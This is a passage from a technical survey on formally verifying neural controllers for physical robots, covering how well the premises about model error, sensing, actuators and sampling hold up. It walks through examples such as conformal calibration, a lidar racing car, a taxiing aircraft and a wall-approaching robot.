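Denser sampling would also help, but the number of samples needed grows quickly. Halving r and q takes about 16 times as many samples for this robot, which has two state variables and two commands, and about 65,000 times as many for a quadrotor with twelve state variables and four commands.

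The more basic difficulty is that Sangeerth and Jagtap assume L₂ and L₃ exist and then estimate them from a finite number of samples. The steepest slope found between samples is only a lower bound on the true constant, but the theorem needs an upper bound. If the cart's track has a pothole 2 centimetres wide between two test points, the tests miss both the error there and the steep slope at its edge. An estimate can extrapolate beyond the steepest observed slope, but this again assumes that the unobserved places are like the observed ones.

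Some plants may have no useful Lipschitz constant. In Shen and Chou's block-pushing task, a pusher that just catches a corner of the block turns it, while one slightly to the side misses, so the next state can change abruptly with the pusher's position. Where motion is smoother, physical knowledge can supply a valid constant. For example, a motor's maximum force and the smallest mass it has to move limit the acceleration. Using these limits still means trusting an equation, but a much simpler one than a full model. *Certified Neural Approximations* includes this option, since its linear bounds can come from a Lipschitz constant and the value of f at the centre of each box.

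This work uses only simulator data and leaves real machines to future work. Moving to them is a big step, because a simulator can start from any exact state and give the same result every time. A real robot never starts from exactly the same state twice, and even if it did, vibration or friction could lead to different outcomes. No Lipschitz constant is compatible with two different errors at the same point, so engineers would have to separate the noise from the part of the error that varies smoothly, and bound each.

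### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up the claim about every point and instead bounds the probability that a new run goes wrong. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the rule. Give each of K calibration runs a score, such as the largest prediction error during the run. To cover a new run with probability at least 1 − δ, compute

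p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number,

and take the p-th smallest score as the bound C. If p is greater than K, the bound is infinite.

If the old runs and the new one are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 scores (ignoring ties). The chance that it is among the p smallest is therefore p/(K + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. This proof does not depend on how the surrogate works or on the shape of the error distribution.

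A finite bound requires p ≤ K, which means K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. For 99% coverage, δ is 0.01 and the minimum is 0.99/0.01 = 99 runs. With 99 runs, p is 99, so C is the largest observed error. With 98 runs, p is still 99, which exceeds K, so the rule returns infinity. For 99.99% coverage, the minimum is 0.9999/0.0001 = 9,999 runs.

If the score is the largest one-step error in a run, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one-step error in the new run is at most C, so the induction in the inclusion theorem holds for that run with e = C. The proof does not need to show that the sets stay inside D, because the score already covers every state the run visits.

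Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, score the whole trajectory instead. They train a surrogate that predicts all the states of a run from its starting state, and a verifier computes a set containing all the surrogate's predictions. Each calibration run gets a single score, its largest weighted error over all coordinates and times. They then widen the set according to the conformal bound. By their theorem, a new trajectory stays inside the widened set throughout with at least the chosen probability.

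Using one score per run requires far fewer calibration runs than an earlier method, which bounded every coordinate at every time step separately and added up the failure probabilities. For a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables and 100 time steps, the earlier method would have needed at least 24 million calibration runs to reach 99.99% coverage. Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000, and all 10,000 fresh test runs stayed inside the set.

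A coverage figure like 99% applies to each run, so an arm that performs 1,000 tasks a day may leave its set ten times a day on average (though leaving the set doesn't necessarily mean hitting anything). The figure is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so the coverage for the one they have may be higher or lower. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of the coverage for a fixed calibration set. With 99 runs and a target of 99%, there is a 37% chance that the true coverage is below 99%, and about a 5% chance that it is below 97%. To be 95% sure of at least 99% coverage, engineers who use the largest observed error need 299 runs, and for 99.99% coverage they need about 30,000.

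This method adds the assumption of exchangeability, and Hashemi and colleagues study what happens when it fails. They assume that no event's probability differs by more than τ between calibration and deployment (a limit on the total variation distance). Calibrating for 95% coverage then guarantees at least 95% minus τ in deployment. Guaranteeing 99% in deployment requires calibrating for slightly more than 99% plus τ, which is impossible if τ is 1% or more. Engineers can therefore guarantee high coverage only under very small shifts, unless they know something more specific about the shift.

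One experiment calibrated on a simulated oscillator and then raised the standard deviation of its noise from 0.1 to about 0.138. A set that ignored this change was supposed to cover 77% of runs but covered 56.5%. A set that allowed for a shift of up to τ = 0.225 covered 95.9%. The allowance worked, but its required size was known because the "real" system was a modified version of the simulator. The paper notes that τ is "usually not known a priori" and can be estimated from data. Its own estimates used 300,000 trajectories. For the quadcopter, whose runs last five seconds, that many real flights would take more than 17 days in the air. Anyone with that much real flight data could calibrate on it directly and would not need τ.

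### Variables missing from the surrogate's state

A surrogate predicts the next state only from the variables it has, but the plant also responds to others. Suppose the cart's motor weakens as it warms up, so that a command u moves the cart by 0.5u when the motor is cold and by 0.4u when it is hot. The surrogate has no temperature variable. If it was trained on cold data, its prediction at position 0, where the controller outputs 1, is exact when the motor is cold and wrong by 0.1 metres when it is hot. Wear and load have similar effects. An arm moving 10 kilograms that picks up 2 more accelerates about 17% less under the same force.

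As with friction or wind, this is harmless in the inclusion theorem if e covers every temperature that the operating domain permits, even though the error from a hot motor has the same sign at every step. The trouble is in finding such an e, and it takes a different form in each method:

- Equations that omit temperature can be matched perfectly by a network, and the certificate will be valid for both.
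- Recordings from cold mornings yield disturbance sets that fit cold mornings.
- A sampled error can differ between two visits to the same state, so it has no Lipschitz constant until someone fixes the temperature or adds it to the state.
- In conformal prediction, 99 runs on one morning contain 99 samples of the small random disturbances but perhaps only one of the temperature. They may be exchangeable with one another and still not with a run in July.

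Some models in the robot experiments lacked a variable that affected the robot's behavior. Tang and Althoff's model had no state variable for the mounting's tilt, and it failed when the mounting tilted. In the arm that Liu and colleagues studied, a command already on its way to the motor affects the next state, but the simplest models have no variable for it. Adding the delay to the model made part of the apparent disturbance predictable.

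If engineers can measure the hidden variable, the best remedy is to add it to the state. Otherwise they can restrict the operating domain, for instance to a range of temperatures and loads, and test at the extremes of that range. Some researchers let the controller adapt to the hidden variable instead. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that its adaptive method balanced reward and safety well when the hidden parameters moved outside their training range, while non-adaptive methods failed. These are average results in simulation, so they don't supply an e. None of these remedies helps with a variable nobody has thought of, a gap similar to the unforeseen hazard in premise 1.

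### Data gathered under another controller

Data gathered under one controller may be a poor guide to how the plant behaves under another, because the second controller sends different commands and takes the plant to different states. The certificate against equations is less affected by this problem because it covers every state and command in its region, whichever controller chose them. But engineers still have to check the equations against the machine, and the data for that check are also gathered under a particular controller.

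The arm experiment shows this most clearly. Liu and colleagues collected their first data with a hand-tuned controller, then had an optimizer choose new controller settings using models that conformed to all of those data. With the simplest model, the optimizer raised the first joint's natural frequency from 20 to 100. The controller's correction per unit of position error grows with the square of this frequency, so it became 25 times stronger. The settings chosen with models that left out the delay made the real robot unstable. With the most detailed model, the optimizer chose a frequency of about 19 for the same joint, and the recordings from the next run conformed to that model.

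The paper gives two reasons for the failures: conformance of reachable sets doesn't guarantee that the plant is stable when the model is, and the first tests hadn't excited the dynamics that mattered. The missing variable and the change of controller also compounded each other. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly affects a gentle controller, so it looked like a small disturbance in the data collected with one.

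*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) warns that a conformal guarantee likewise "does not automatically extend to policy-shifted rollouts" (runs under a changed controller). *V-OCBF* (2025) measured a related effect in a simulated vehicle task, using a safety filter, which corrects dangerous commands, trained from a fixed data set. The filter scored 98.28% on safety when it used a learned dynamics model only in operation. A comparison method that also used the learned model in training scored 94.64%, with roughly three times as many failures. *V-OCBF* attributes the drop to training that relied on the model for actions outside the data set.

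Engineers can respond by collecting new data whenever the controller changes. Liu and colleagues do this in a loop: they design a controller, run it, check whether the new recordings conform, and start again with the enlarged data set if they don't. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) first trains its dynamics model on random actions, then gathers new trajectories under the latest controller in every round of training. A conformal guarantee, however, requires calibration runs made after the last change. If engineers adjust the controller because they dislike the calibration results, they need a new calibration set.

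This means engineers have to run the controller on the machine before there is evidence that it is safe. Liu and colleagues point out that deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. Engineers can start at low speed, behind a barrier, and widen the tested region gradually, but the early data then come from conditions milder than those of deployment.

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) instead allows a robot to leave the region its data cover, since a shortage of data will sometimes force it to. The planner uses conformal error bounds that depend on the state and command, so it can favor routes where the model is accurate. When the robot leaves the familiar region, the planner updates the bounds from new measurements and plans more cautiously, for example by keeping the robot further from obstacles. The guarantee is probabilistic, and the updates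 can only use model errors that have already been measured.

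## Does the controller know the state? Sensors and estimation

In most proofs about neural control loops, the controller reads the plant's exact state. Akinwande and colleagues define a controller as a function from states to commands, and the loop g(x) = f(x, π(x)) that Li and colleagues verify has the same form. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the verification literature has focused on this case. On a real machine, software estimates the state as x̂ from sensor readings, and the controller computes π(x̂). The loop is then f(x, π(x̂)), which can behave quite differently from f(x, π(x)). Premise 3 assumes that x̂ stays within s of x, which helps only if the verification tool allowed for errors of that size.

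### An error at the start and an error at every step

The starting box does not account for sensor errors at later steps, just as it does not account for later prediction errors.

Take again the plant whose next state is 1.1x + u, now with the controller u = −0.2x̂. With exact readings, the next state is 0.9x. Every start between −0.1 and 0.1 then shrinks towards 0, and a tool can easily prove that x never goes above 0.15. Now let each reading be wrong by some v no larger than 0.1. The next state becomes

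1.1x − 0.2(x + v) = 0.9x − 0.2v.

If the sensor always reads 0.1 too low, the last term adds 0.02 at every step. Starting from 0.1, the state climbs to 0.11, then 0.119, passes 0.15 at the seventh step, and approaches 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. A larger starting box doesn't help, because the computed sets still shrink towards 0, so the tool has to add the error at every step.

A box of possible starting states is enough to account for sensor error when the controller takes only one reading, as DiffReach's planner does each time it replans. A network that reads its sensors ten times a second gets a new error with each reading, and the starting box doesn't cover the later ones.

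### Bounding the estimate's error

The simplest assumption about sensing is that each component of the estimation error, x̂ − x, stays within a fixed limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) verifies control loops under this assumption. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis works backwards from the failure states. For each state and time, it computes how close the loop will come to failure if everything uncertain takes its worst allowed value from then on. Lin and colleagues fix the controller and look for the worst estimation error at each instant, whereas the usual version assumes that the controller sees the true state and picks the best command. When the controller is a neural network, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for any estimate within the limits, and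 then allow every command in that range.

They justify the fixed limits by pointing out that one can always choose them large enough to contain every error met in deployment, but that requires knowing before deployment how large those errors could be.

One of their test cases is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a short formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues ran the network on simulated test images, recorded its errors, and set the limits to cover a chosen share of them. With limits that cover 99.68% of the errors, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for the full 20 seconds. At 99.7%, the same controller fails, although controllers with other steering gains still pass.

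These percentages are per image, but safety depends on the whole run. At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, about 47% of runs would include at least one error outside the 99.68% limits. One such error would seldom push the aircraft off the runway, since the analysis already allows for the worst permitted error at every instant, but the theorem wouldn't cover that run. Successive images look alike, so large errors probably cluster, affecting fewer runs but lasting longer in each.

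The limit can also change over time. In another test, a lunar rover drives in the dark and tracks its position by comparing successive camera images, so its errors accumulate. Lin and colleagues let the limit grow by 0.1 metres per second for each position coordinate and 0.02 radians per second for the heading, and reset it to zero when the rover turns on its headlights. This lets them compute how long the rover can safely drive with the lights off. The growth rates are assumptions, and somebody would have to measure them on a real rover.

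They also simulated 10,000 trajectories from each point of a grid, with random errors, and these missed many of the unsafe states. The linear example suggests that this is because errors of random sign mostly cancel, while a constant error of the same size carries the state past 0.15. Random tests are therefore weak evidence about how a biased sensor might affect the system. The method was also less conservative than NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets of states through the control loop. On a simplified rover problem, NNV's sets of possibly unsafe states had 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of the method's sets.

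*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) uses a limit on the reading's error that depends on the reading itself. A controller can use this limit to adjust its safety margin, because it has access to the reading but not the true state. Oruganti and colleagues add the furthest the state can move before the next sample, including any movement caused by disturbances. If a reading is accurate to 5 centimetres and a robot moves at up to 2 metres per second between samples 0.1 seconds apart, its true position may be up to 25 centimetres from the last reading. The controller has to choose commands that are safe for every state within that distance. Oruganti and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot.

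In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) say that worst-case limits on perception error may be impossible without "strong and often unrealistic assumptions", so they use limits that hold with a chosen probability. They divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to find an error limit for each. For 95% confidence with seven regions, they allow each limit a failure probability of 5%/7, or about 0.7%. If every limit holds throughout a run, the worst-case reachable sets computed from the limits contain that run, so the 95% confidence also applies to the sets.

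Their example is Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images, and its errors are much larger on some parts of the track than on others. With one error limit for the whole track, the largest reachable set had a size of 0.939. Dividing the track into seven regions with separate limits reduced this to 0.115, about half the 0.225 that an earlier method achieved with limits that vary over time. The computation took about five times as long with seven regions as with a single limit.

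The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are exact, and that new runs use the same controller and distribution of starting states as the calibration runs. Waite and colleagues also give the controller the car's true velocity, because a single image doesn't show it. They therefore use a measured error for one of the two state variables and assume zero error for velocity.

### Estimators with memory

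A controller that needs velocity but has only a position sensor must combine readings taken at different times. If two position readings are taken 0.1 seconds apart, each accurate to within 1 centimetre, dividing their difference by the elapsed time gives a velocity that can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second, even if the true velocity is constant. More refined estimators update a running estimate with each new reading, so the current error depends on earlier errors.

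Engineers can still bound the error by s, as premise 3 does, if they have evidence about how the whole estimator behaves over time. Otherwise they need to include the estimator's memory in the closed loop, and the verifier has to track the pair (x, x̂) rather than x alone. Liu and colleagues included the velocity-estimating software in the most detailed model they fitted to their robot arm for much the same reason.

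*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) verifies loops of this kind. At each step, the estimator predicts the next state from the plant's equations, and a neural network corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual reading and the one the estimate implied. The verified state combines x with the estimation error x̂ − x. Yang and colleagues train a Lyapunov function for this combined state. The function is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases at every step. A loop that starts where the function is below a certified level stays in that region and converges to the target. If the region contains no unsafe states, this also proves safety.

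They did this for a pendulum with only an angle sensor and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and measures its distance to the ground along six lidar rays. (A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light.) Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, compared with 33 seconds and 1.1 hours for similar tasks with controllers that read the true state.

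Yang and colleagues assume that only the initial conditions are uncertain. They allow the state estimate to start out wrong but assume every later sensor reading is exact, so the proof doesn't cover a sensor that is slightly wrong at every step.

The estimator also contains the plant's equations. If the plant obeys those equations exactly, an estimate that is ever exactly right stays right. On a real machine, the model error e enters the estimate. If an estimator halves its error at each step while model error adds at most e, the estimation error can approach e + e/2 + e/4 + …, or 2e. So s in premise 3 depends on e in premise 2, and an engineer who revises one has to revise the other.

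### A racing car in a hallway

Another approach is to model the sensor and verify the network that uses its readings. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, did this for a small racing car with a lidar, then tested the physical car. Few verification projects include such a test.

The car drives at constant throttle, up to about 2.4 metres per second, through hallways joined by right-angle turns. Ten times a second, a neural network reads the lidar and sets the steering angle. The model of the car has four state variables: two position coordinates, speed and heading. The lidar model calculates the length of each ray geometrically, as the car's distance from the wall divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the wall, up to a maximum of 5 metres.

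Even this simple formula is hard to verify. If the wall is 0.75 metres away, turning a ray from 80 to 81 degrees lengthens it by almost half a metre, so a small uncertainty in heading causes a large uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier, Verisig, has to analyze each case separately. The lidar can produce 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40.

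Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve controllers that use 21 rays, six with the learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3. They tried to prove with Verisig that the car, starting anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. Verisig proved this for ten of the controllers and ran out of time on the other two.

They then drove the car ten times with each controller in a real hallway of the same dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of the reflective surfaces. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, a weaker condition than staying 0.3 metres away. The totals below are sums of their results.

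| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, TD3 (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Verified, DDPG (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| All verified (10) | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Not verified, DDPG (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs in one hallway and 36 of 100 in the other. The theorem rules out any crash if its premises hold, so at least one premise was false.

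The evidence strongly suggests that sensing errors caused the crashes. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface and doesn't return, the lidar registers nothing there. Covering the shiny surfaces raised the number of safe runs from 64 to 90, with the car, the controllers and the hallway's dimensions unchanged. Ivanov and colleagues also removed five rays at random near the turn in simulation, and four verified controllers were then safe in only 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. In the unmodified physical hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, respectively. They attribute the remaining crashes in the covered hallway to lidar faults too, since they couldn't eliminate every reflection.

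None of this shows that the model premise held. The equations ignore sideways slip. Ivanov and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy from this, but they didn't derive an error bound for the car's motion.

Ivanov and colleagues checked the lidar model before the runs. With the car standing still in a known position, more than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the prediction. The check left out the reflected rays, which caused the crashes. Up to a tenth of the other rays, or about two in a scan of 21, could also be off by more than 5 centimetres, while the lidar equations in the proof have no error term. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the larger errors came from measuring the car's orientation imprecisely, which is plausible because the slanted rays are so sensitive to it.

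A single error limit s would not solve this well. If a wall 1 metre away reads as 5 metres, s must be at least 4 metres, and hardly any controller could be proved safe if every ray might be that wrong. It would be more useful to assume that all rays are accurate to a few centimetres except for a handful that may be missing. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a controller that could cope with missing rays, but the learning algorithms they used failed to produce one.

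The experiment gives little evidence that verified controllers perform better than unverified ones. Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe performance when there are no reflections, but in the covered hallway both the verified controllers and the two unverified ones mostly succeeded. In the unmodified hallway, 64% of runs with verified controllers were safe, compared with 40% for unverified ones, but this difference comes from the learning algorithm. Among the DDPG controllers, 35% of runs with verified controllers were safe, compared with 40% for unverified ones.

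### Replacing the camera with a network

Cameras are harder to model than lidars, but for very simple scenes one can still write down how the image depends on the state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) splits a scene into objects, moves each one according to the state, layers them back together, and bounds the value of every pixel. Its test problems are CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, three standard simulated control tasks. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note that there is no established way to describe mathematically all the images a system might encounter when viewing a real runway.

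*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to produce the images instead. It uses the aircraft-taxiing problem that Lin and colleagues later adopted. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two latent variables, numbers that stand for whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a painted dash is in view. It outputs an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format the controller reads. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network that existing tools can verify, with four inputs and one output, the steering command.

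Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They then trained a smaller network to imitate it, because the verifier couldn't handle the original design. After dividing the state space into 16,384 cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. In this analysis, the steering command changes only once a second.

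The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it needs a validity premise for this second learned model, in addition to any premise about the plant's dynamics. It is enough that, for every state in the operating domain and every image the real camera could record there, some allowed setting of the latent variables leads the controller to nearly the same command, even if the generated image doesn't match the real one pixel by pixel. The allowance a for actuator error can include any remaining difference in the command.

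Katz and colleagues compute the distance, in pixel values, from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, which doesn't test this condition directly. The measure is good for comparing generators, and it exposed one that had failed to learn the gaps and dashes of the centreline properly. But a small difference in pixels can still change the command a lot, unless there is also a bound on how sharply the controller responds to its input. The training images also come from the simulator, so they can't show how a real camera differs from it. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

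They also narrowed the range of the two latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced artefacts near the edges of the original range. This hardly worsened their distance measure. Such a range is still hard to interpret physically, since neither variable corresponds to a known quantity such as brightness.

*Stochastic World Models* addresses this problem with latent variables that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a box of latent values describes a range of conditions that an engineer can inspect. It tests the approach on a simulated car that must brake before an obstacle. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, its generator scored 0.713 for greyscale pictures the network hadn't seen, compared with 0.449 for an earlier generator. In colour, the scores were 0.823 and 0.489.

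The braking results show that verification can advance without progress on the sensing premise. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the greyscale problem undecided. The new procedure decided all 10,000 cells of the state space, proving 6,536 safe and finding unsafe trajectories in the other 3,464. But it used the earlier generator, which scored 0.449, so these results apply to a camera model that reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses much of its structure.

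With the better colour generator, the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe, found 3,498 unsafe and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all because it hadn't analysed them yet. The camera supplies only the distance to the obstacle, and the controller receives the car's true speed. The training images come from runs in which the controller acted on the true state, so they may underrepresent places a car with a mistaken estimate would reach.

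The colour result also required a different perception network, because the original uses attention, which verifiers still bound inefficiently. The replacement's distance estimates are off by 0.384 metres on average, compared with 0.166 metres for the original.

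## Actuators, delay and what happens between samples

Even when a controller has the exact state, its motors don't apply its commands perfectly or exactly on time. Premise 4 bounds the actuator error by a, and premise 5 covers timing. The two premises overlap, because a motor that responds late applies the wrong command in the meantime.

### From the command to the motion

Suppose the controller commands a wheel speed of 0.537 metres per second. The motor's driver accepts only certain values and rounds the command to the nearest one (quantisation). If the command is above the motor's limit, the driver applies the limit instead (saturation), and it may also restrict how quickly the speed can change (a rate limit). The command takes a few milliseconds to arrive (transport delay), and the wheel then takes time to gather speed (lag). A very small command may produce no movement, because friction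 or slack in the gears absorbs it (a dead zone). A damaged motor may deliver only part of the commanded speed.

For some of these effects, a is easy to work out. Rounding to the nearest level causes an error of at most half a level. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains controllers for robot hands in simulation, models a dead zone by setting a motor's torque to zero whenever the joint is within a threshold of its target position. If a joint normally responds with 50 newton-metres per radian and the threshold is 0.01 radians, the motor can lose up to 0.5 newton-metres of torque, so a must be at least 0.5 newton-metres. A fixed saturation limit needs no allowance, because engineers can include it in the controller they verify. Capping u between −1 and 1 equals ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1, which a network verifier can treat as one more layer.

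The surrogate may already account for some of these effects, depending on which inputs engineers recorded for its training. If they recorded the torque that reached the joint, the surrogate doesn't model the motor. If they recorded the commands that the computer sent, the motor becomes part of the plant, so the motor's errors count towards e and a can be zero. But a surrogate that predicts one step ahead from the current state and command can learn only effects that depend on that state and command.

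| Effect | Can a one-step surrogate trained on commands learn it? |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Yes, to within about half a level |
| Saturation | Yes, if the training commands reached the limit |
| Dead zone | Yes, but only for that gearbox in that state of wear |
| Battery voltage, temperature | Only as they were during data collection |
| Lag, rate limit | Only if the state includes what the motor is already doing |
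| Backlash (slack when a gear reverses) | Only if the inputs include the direction of the last movement |
| Transport delay | Only if the inputs include earlier commands |
| Partial failure | Only if the data include that failure |

A motor's torque scales directly with the battery's voltage, which drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). If the surrogate has no voltage variable, an old battery causes the same kind of error as the cart's hot motor did.

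An error bound doesn't handle partial actuator failure well. If one rotor of a quadrotor loses half its thrust, the bound a has to be half the full range of that rotor's command, and hardly any controller is provably safe with an error that large. It makes more sense to exclude the failure from the operating domain, detect it when it happens, and prove separately what the controller can still do.

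*KlaskTron* (2026) shows how much the motor model can matter. Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues built a robot for a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. They first trained the players in a simulator with an idealised motor controller, and randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters to help the players cope with differences. These players failed immediately on the real robot because the motors couldn't execute their commands. The researchers then recorded 12.5 minutes of real motion and trained a small network to predict the next velocity from the last ten commands and velocities, which cover 0.2 seconds. Players trained with this network worked on the robot straight away, even without the random variation.

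The motor network needed its 0.2 seconds of memory because a full reversal of the peg takes almost that long. Stopping a peg that moves at 0.5 metres per second takes 77 milliseconds, and bringing it up to the same speed in the opposite direction takes another 111, for a total of more than nine control periods. Heavier machines need a longer memory. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), which trains controllers for a skid-steer loader, gives its motor network 1.8 seconds of past commands and wheel speeds, or 90 control periods.

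In a proof, this history becomes part of the state. Ten past commands and ten past velocities, each with two components, add 40 variables for the verifier to track. The starting set also has to include every history the machine may start with.

The motor network's typical error was 0.013 metres per second, but it peaked at 0.049 on three sample trajectories, and a proof has to allow for the peak. The training data included commands of up to 0.7 metres per second, which covers the players' limit of 0.4 in each direction. The magnets add a further error because a peg trails the carriage under the board by about 0.4 centimetres when it changes direction, so measurements of the motors alone wouldn't show exactly where the peg is.

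However, success on a real robot is weak evidence for premise 4. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish that swam in a pool using a controller trained in simulation. Later measurements showed that the motor had a delay of about 14 milliseconds and a torque limit of 2.3 newton-metres, while the simulated motor had no delay and a limit of 1.0 newton-metres. The controller tolerated these differences, but a proof based on the simulated motor would not have covered them.

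### A safe rule that no real motor can follow

Some control rules are safe with a perfect motor and unsafe with any other. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that drives along a corridor towards a wall p metres away. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses a new velocity v, and the robot can't reverse. The controller may choose any v that satisfies

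v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0.

The robot travels at most Tv before the next choice, and Tv is at most p, so it never passes the wall. Teuber and colleagues proved this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, for an unlimited number of cycles.

At the wall, p is 0 and the rule allows only v = 0. If the motor still moves the robot forward at 0.01 metres per second, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier only delays this. Suppose T is 1 second and the motor always adds 0.01 metres per second. A robot commanded to stop a metre away then moves forward a centimetre per cycle and reaches the wall after 100 cycles. Because the robot can't back up, it can't undo these errors, and they eventually use up any safety margin.

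Teuber and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which a good Demon picks a command that the rule permits. A bad Angel, who also controls the environment, then changes the command by any amount up to *a*. The rule is robust if Demon can keep the robot safe whatever Angel does. An ordinary safety proof shows that every permitted command is safe if the motor executes it exactly. Robustness requires every state to have at least one permitted command that is safe even if the motor's execution is off by up to *a*.

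They test robustness by checking whether, in every state the original proof covers, some permitted command remains permitted after every change Angel could make. This is a question about real numbers that an algorithm can decide. If the answer is yes, the rule is robust. A negative answer may be a false alarm, because the machine may never reach the state where the check fails.

The repair is to let the robot reverse, at speeds up to Vmax, and to require

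p − T(v + a) ≥ 0.

At the wall, v can then be at most −a, so the robot backs away at least as fast as the error could push it forward. Teuber and colleagues prove that the two-way rule is robust if a is at most Vmax/2. The half comes from their test, which requires v + a ≤ 0 and v − a ≥ −Vmax at the wall, where Vmax is the fastest reverse speed the rule permits. Both can hold only if 2a ≤ Vmax.

Robustness means that a good command exists, but the deployed controller also has to choose one. In the paper's example, with T = 1 and Vmax = 10, the controller is

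v = 9.5 − 1/(0.01(p + 10)).

This gives −0.5 at the wall. If the position sensor reads 0.25 too high and the motor adds 0.25 to the velocity, the controller computes about −0.256, the motor applies about −0.006, and the robot still doesn't touch the wall. Teuber and colleagues prove that the controller is safe for all position and velocity errors up to 0.25. If the 9.5 were 10, the controller would command exactly zero velocity at the wall, which is safe only if the sensor and motor are perfect.

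A published rule for adaptive cruise control, from an earlier paper that Teuber co-wrote, had the same flaw. It permits any acceleration between −B and A as long as braking at −B would still avoid a crash. In the tightest situation it permits, the car has to brake at exactly −B, and slightly weaker braking causes a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved the new version both safe and robust. They then verified an existing 256-neuron network against it, allowing acceleration errors of up to 1.0. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with about 2 minutes for the version without errors.

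They use the allowance mainly for rounding in the controller's arithmetic, but it also covers motor errors if the total error stays within a. They also write that many case studies of this kind assume ideal sensing, actuation and computation "for simplicity". The inclusion theorem would have exposed the flaw in the ground-robot rule, because it adds the motor error at every step, and the computed positions would gradually have moved into the wall. Either scheme can handle a late command only if somebody can bound how much it differs from the current one.

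### What samples can hide

The ground-robot proof covers every moment, but the inclusion theorem covers only the moments at which the controller takes a sample. Consider a weight on a spring that swings back and forth once a second, without friction. If it starts at displacement q₀ with velocity w₀, its displacement after t seconds is

q(t) = q₀ cos(2πt) + (w₀/2π) sin(2πt).

After exactly one second, the cosine is 1 again and the sine is 0, so the displacement is back at q₀ and the velocity at w₀. A surrogate trained on samples one second apart therefore learns that the next state equals the current one, and it makes no errors on those samples. If the weight starts at rest at +1 metre, the surrogate predicts that it will stay there, but half a second later the real weight is at −1 metre. A proof that the surrogate's predicted displacement never goes below 0 is correct, and premise 2 holds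 with e = 0, yet the claim is false for the real weight.

The motion stays hidden even with a controller. A constant push shifts the point around which the weight swings, but the weight still completes one swing and returns to where it was. A zero-order hold keeps each command constant between samples, so every command seems to have no effect.

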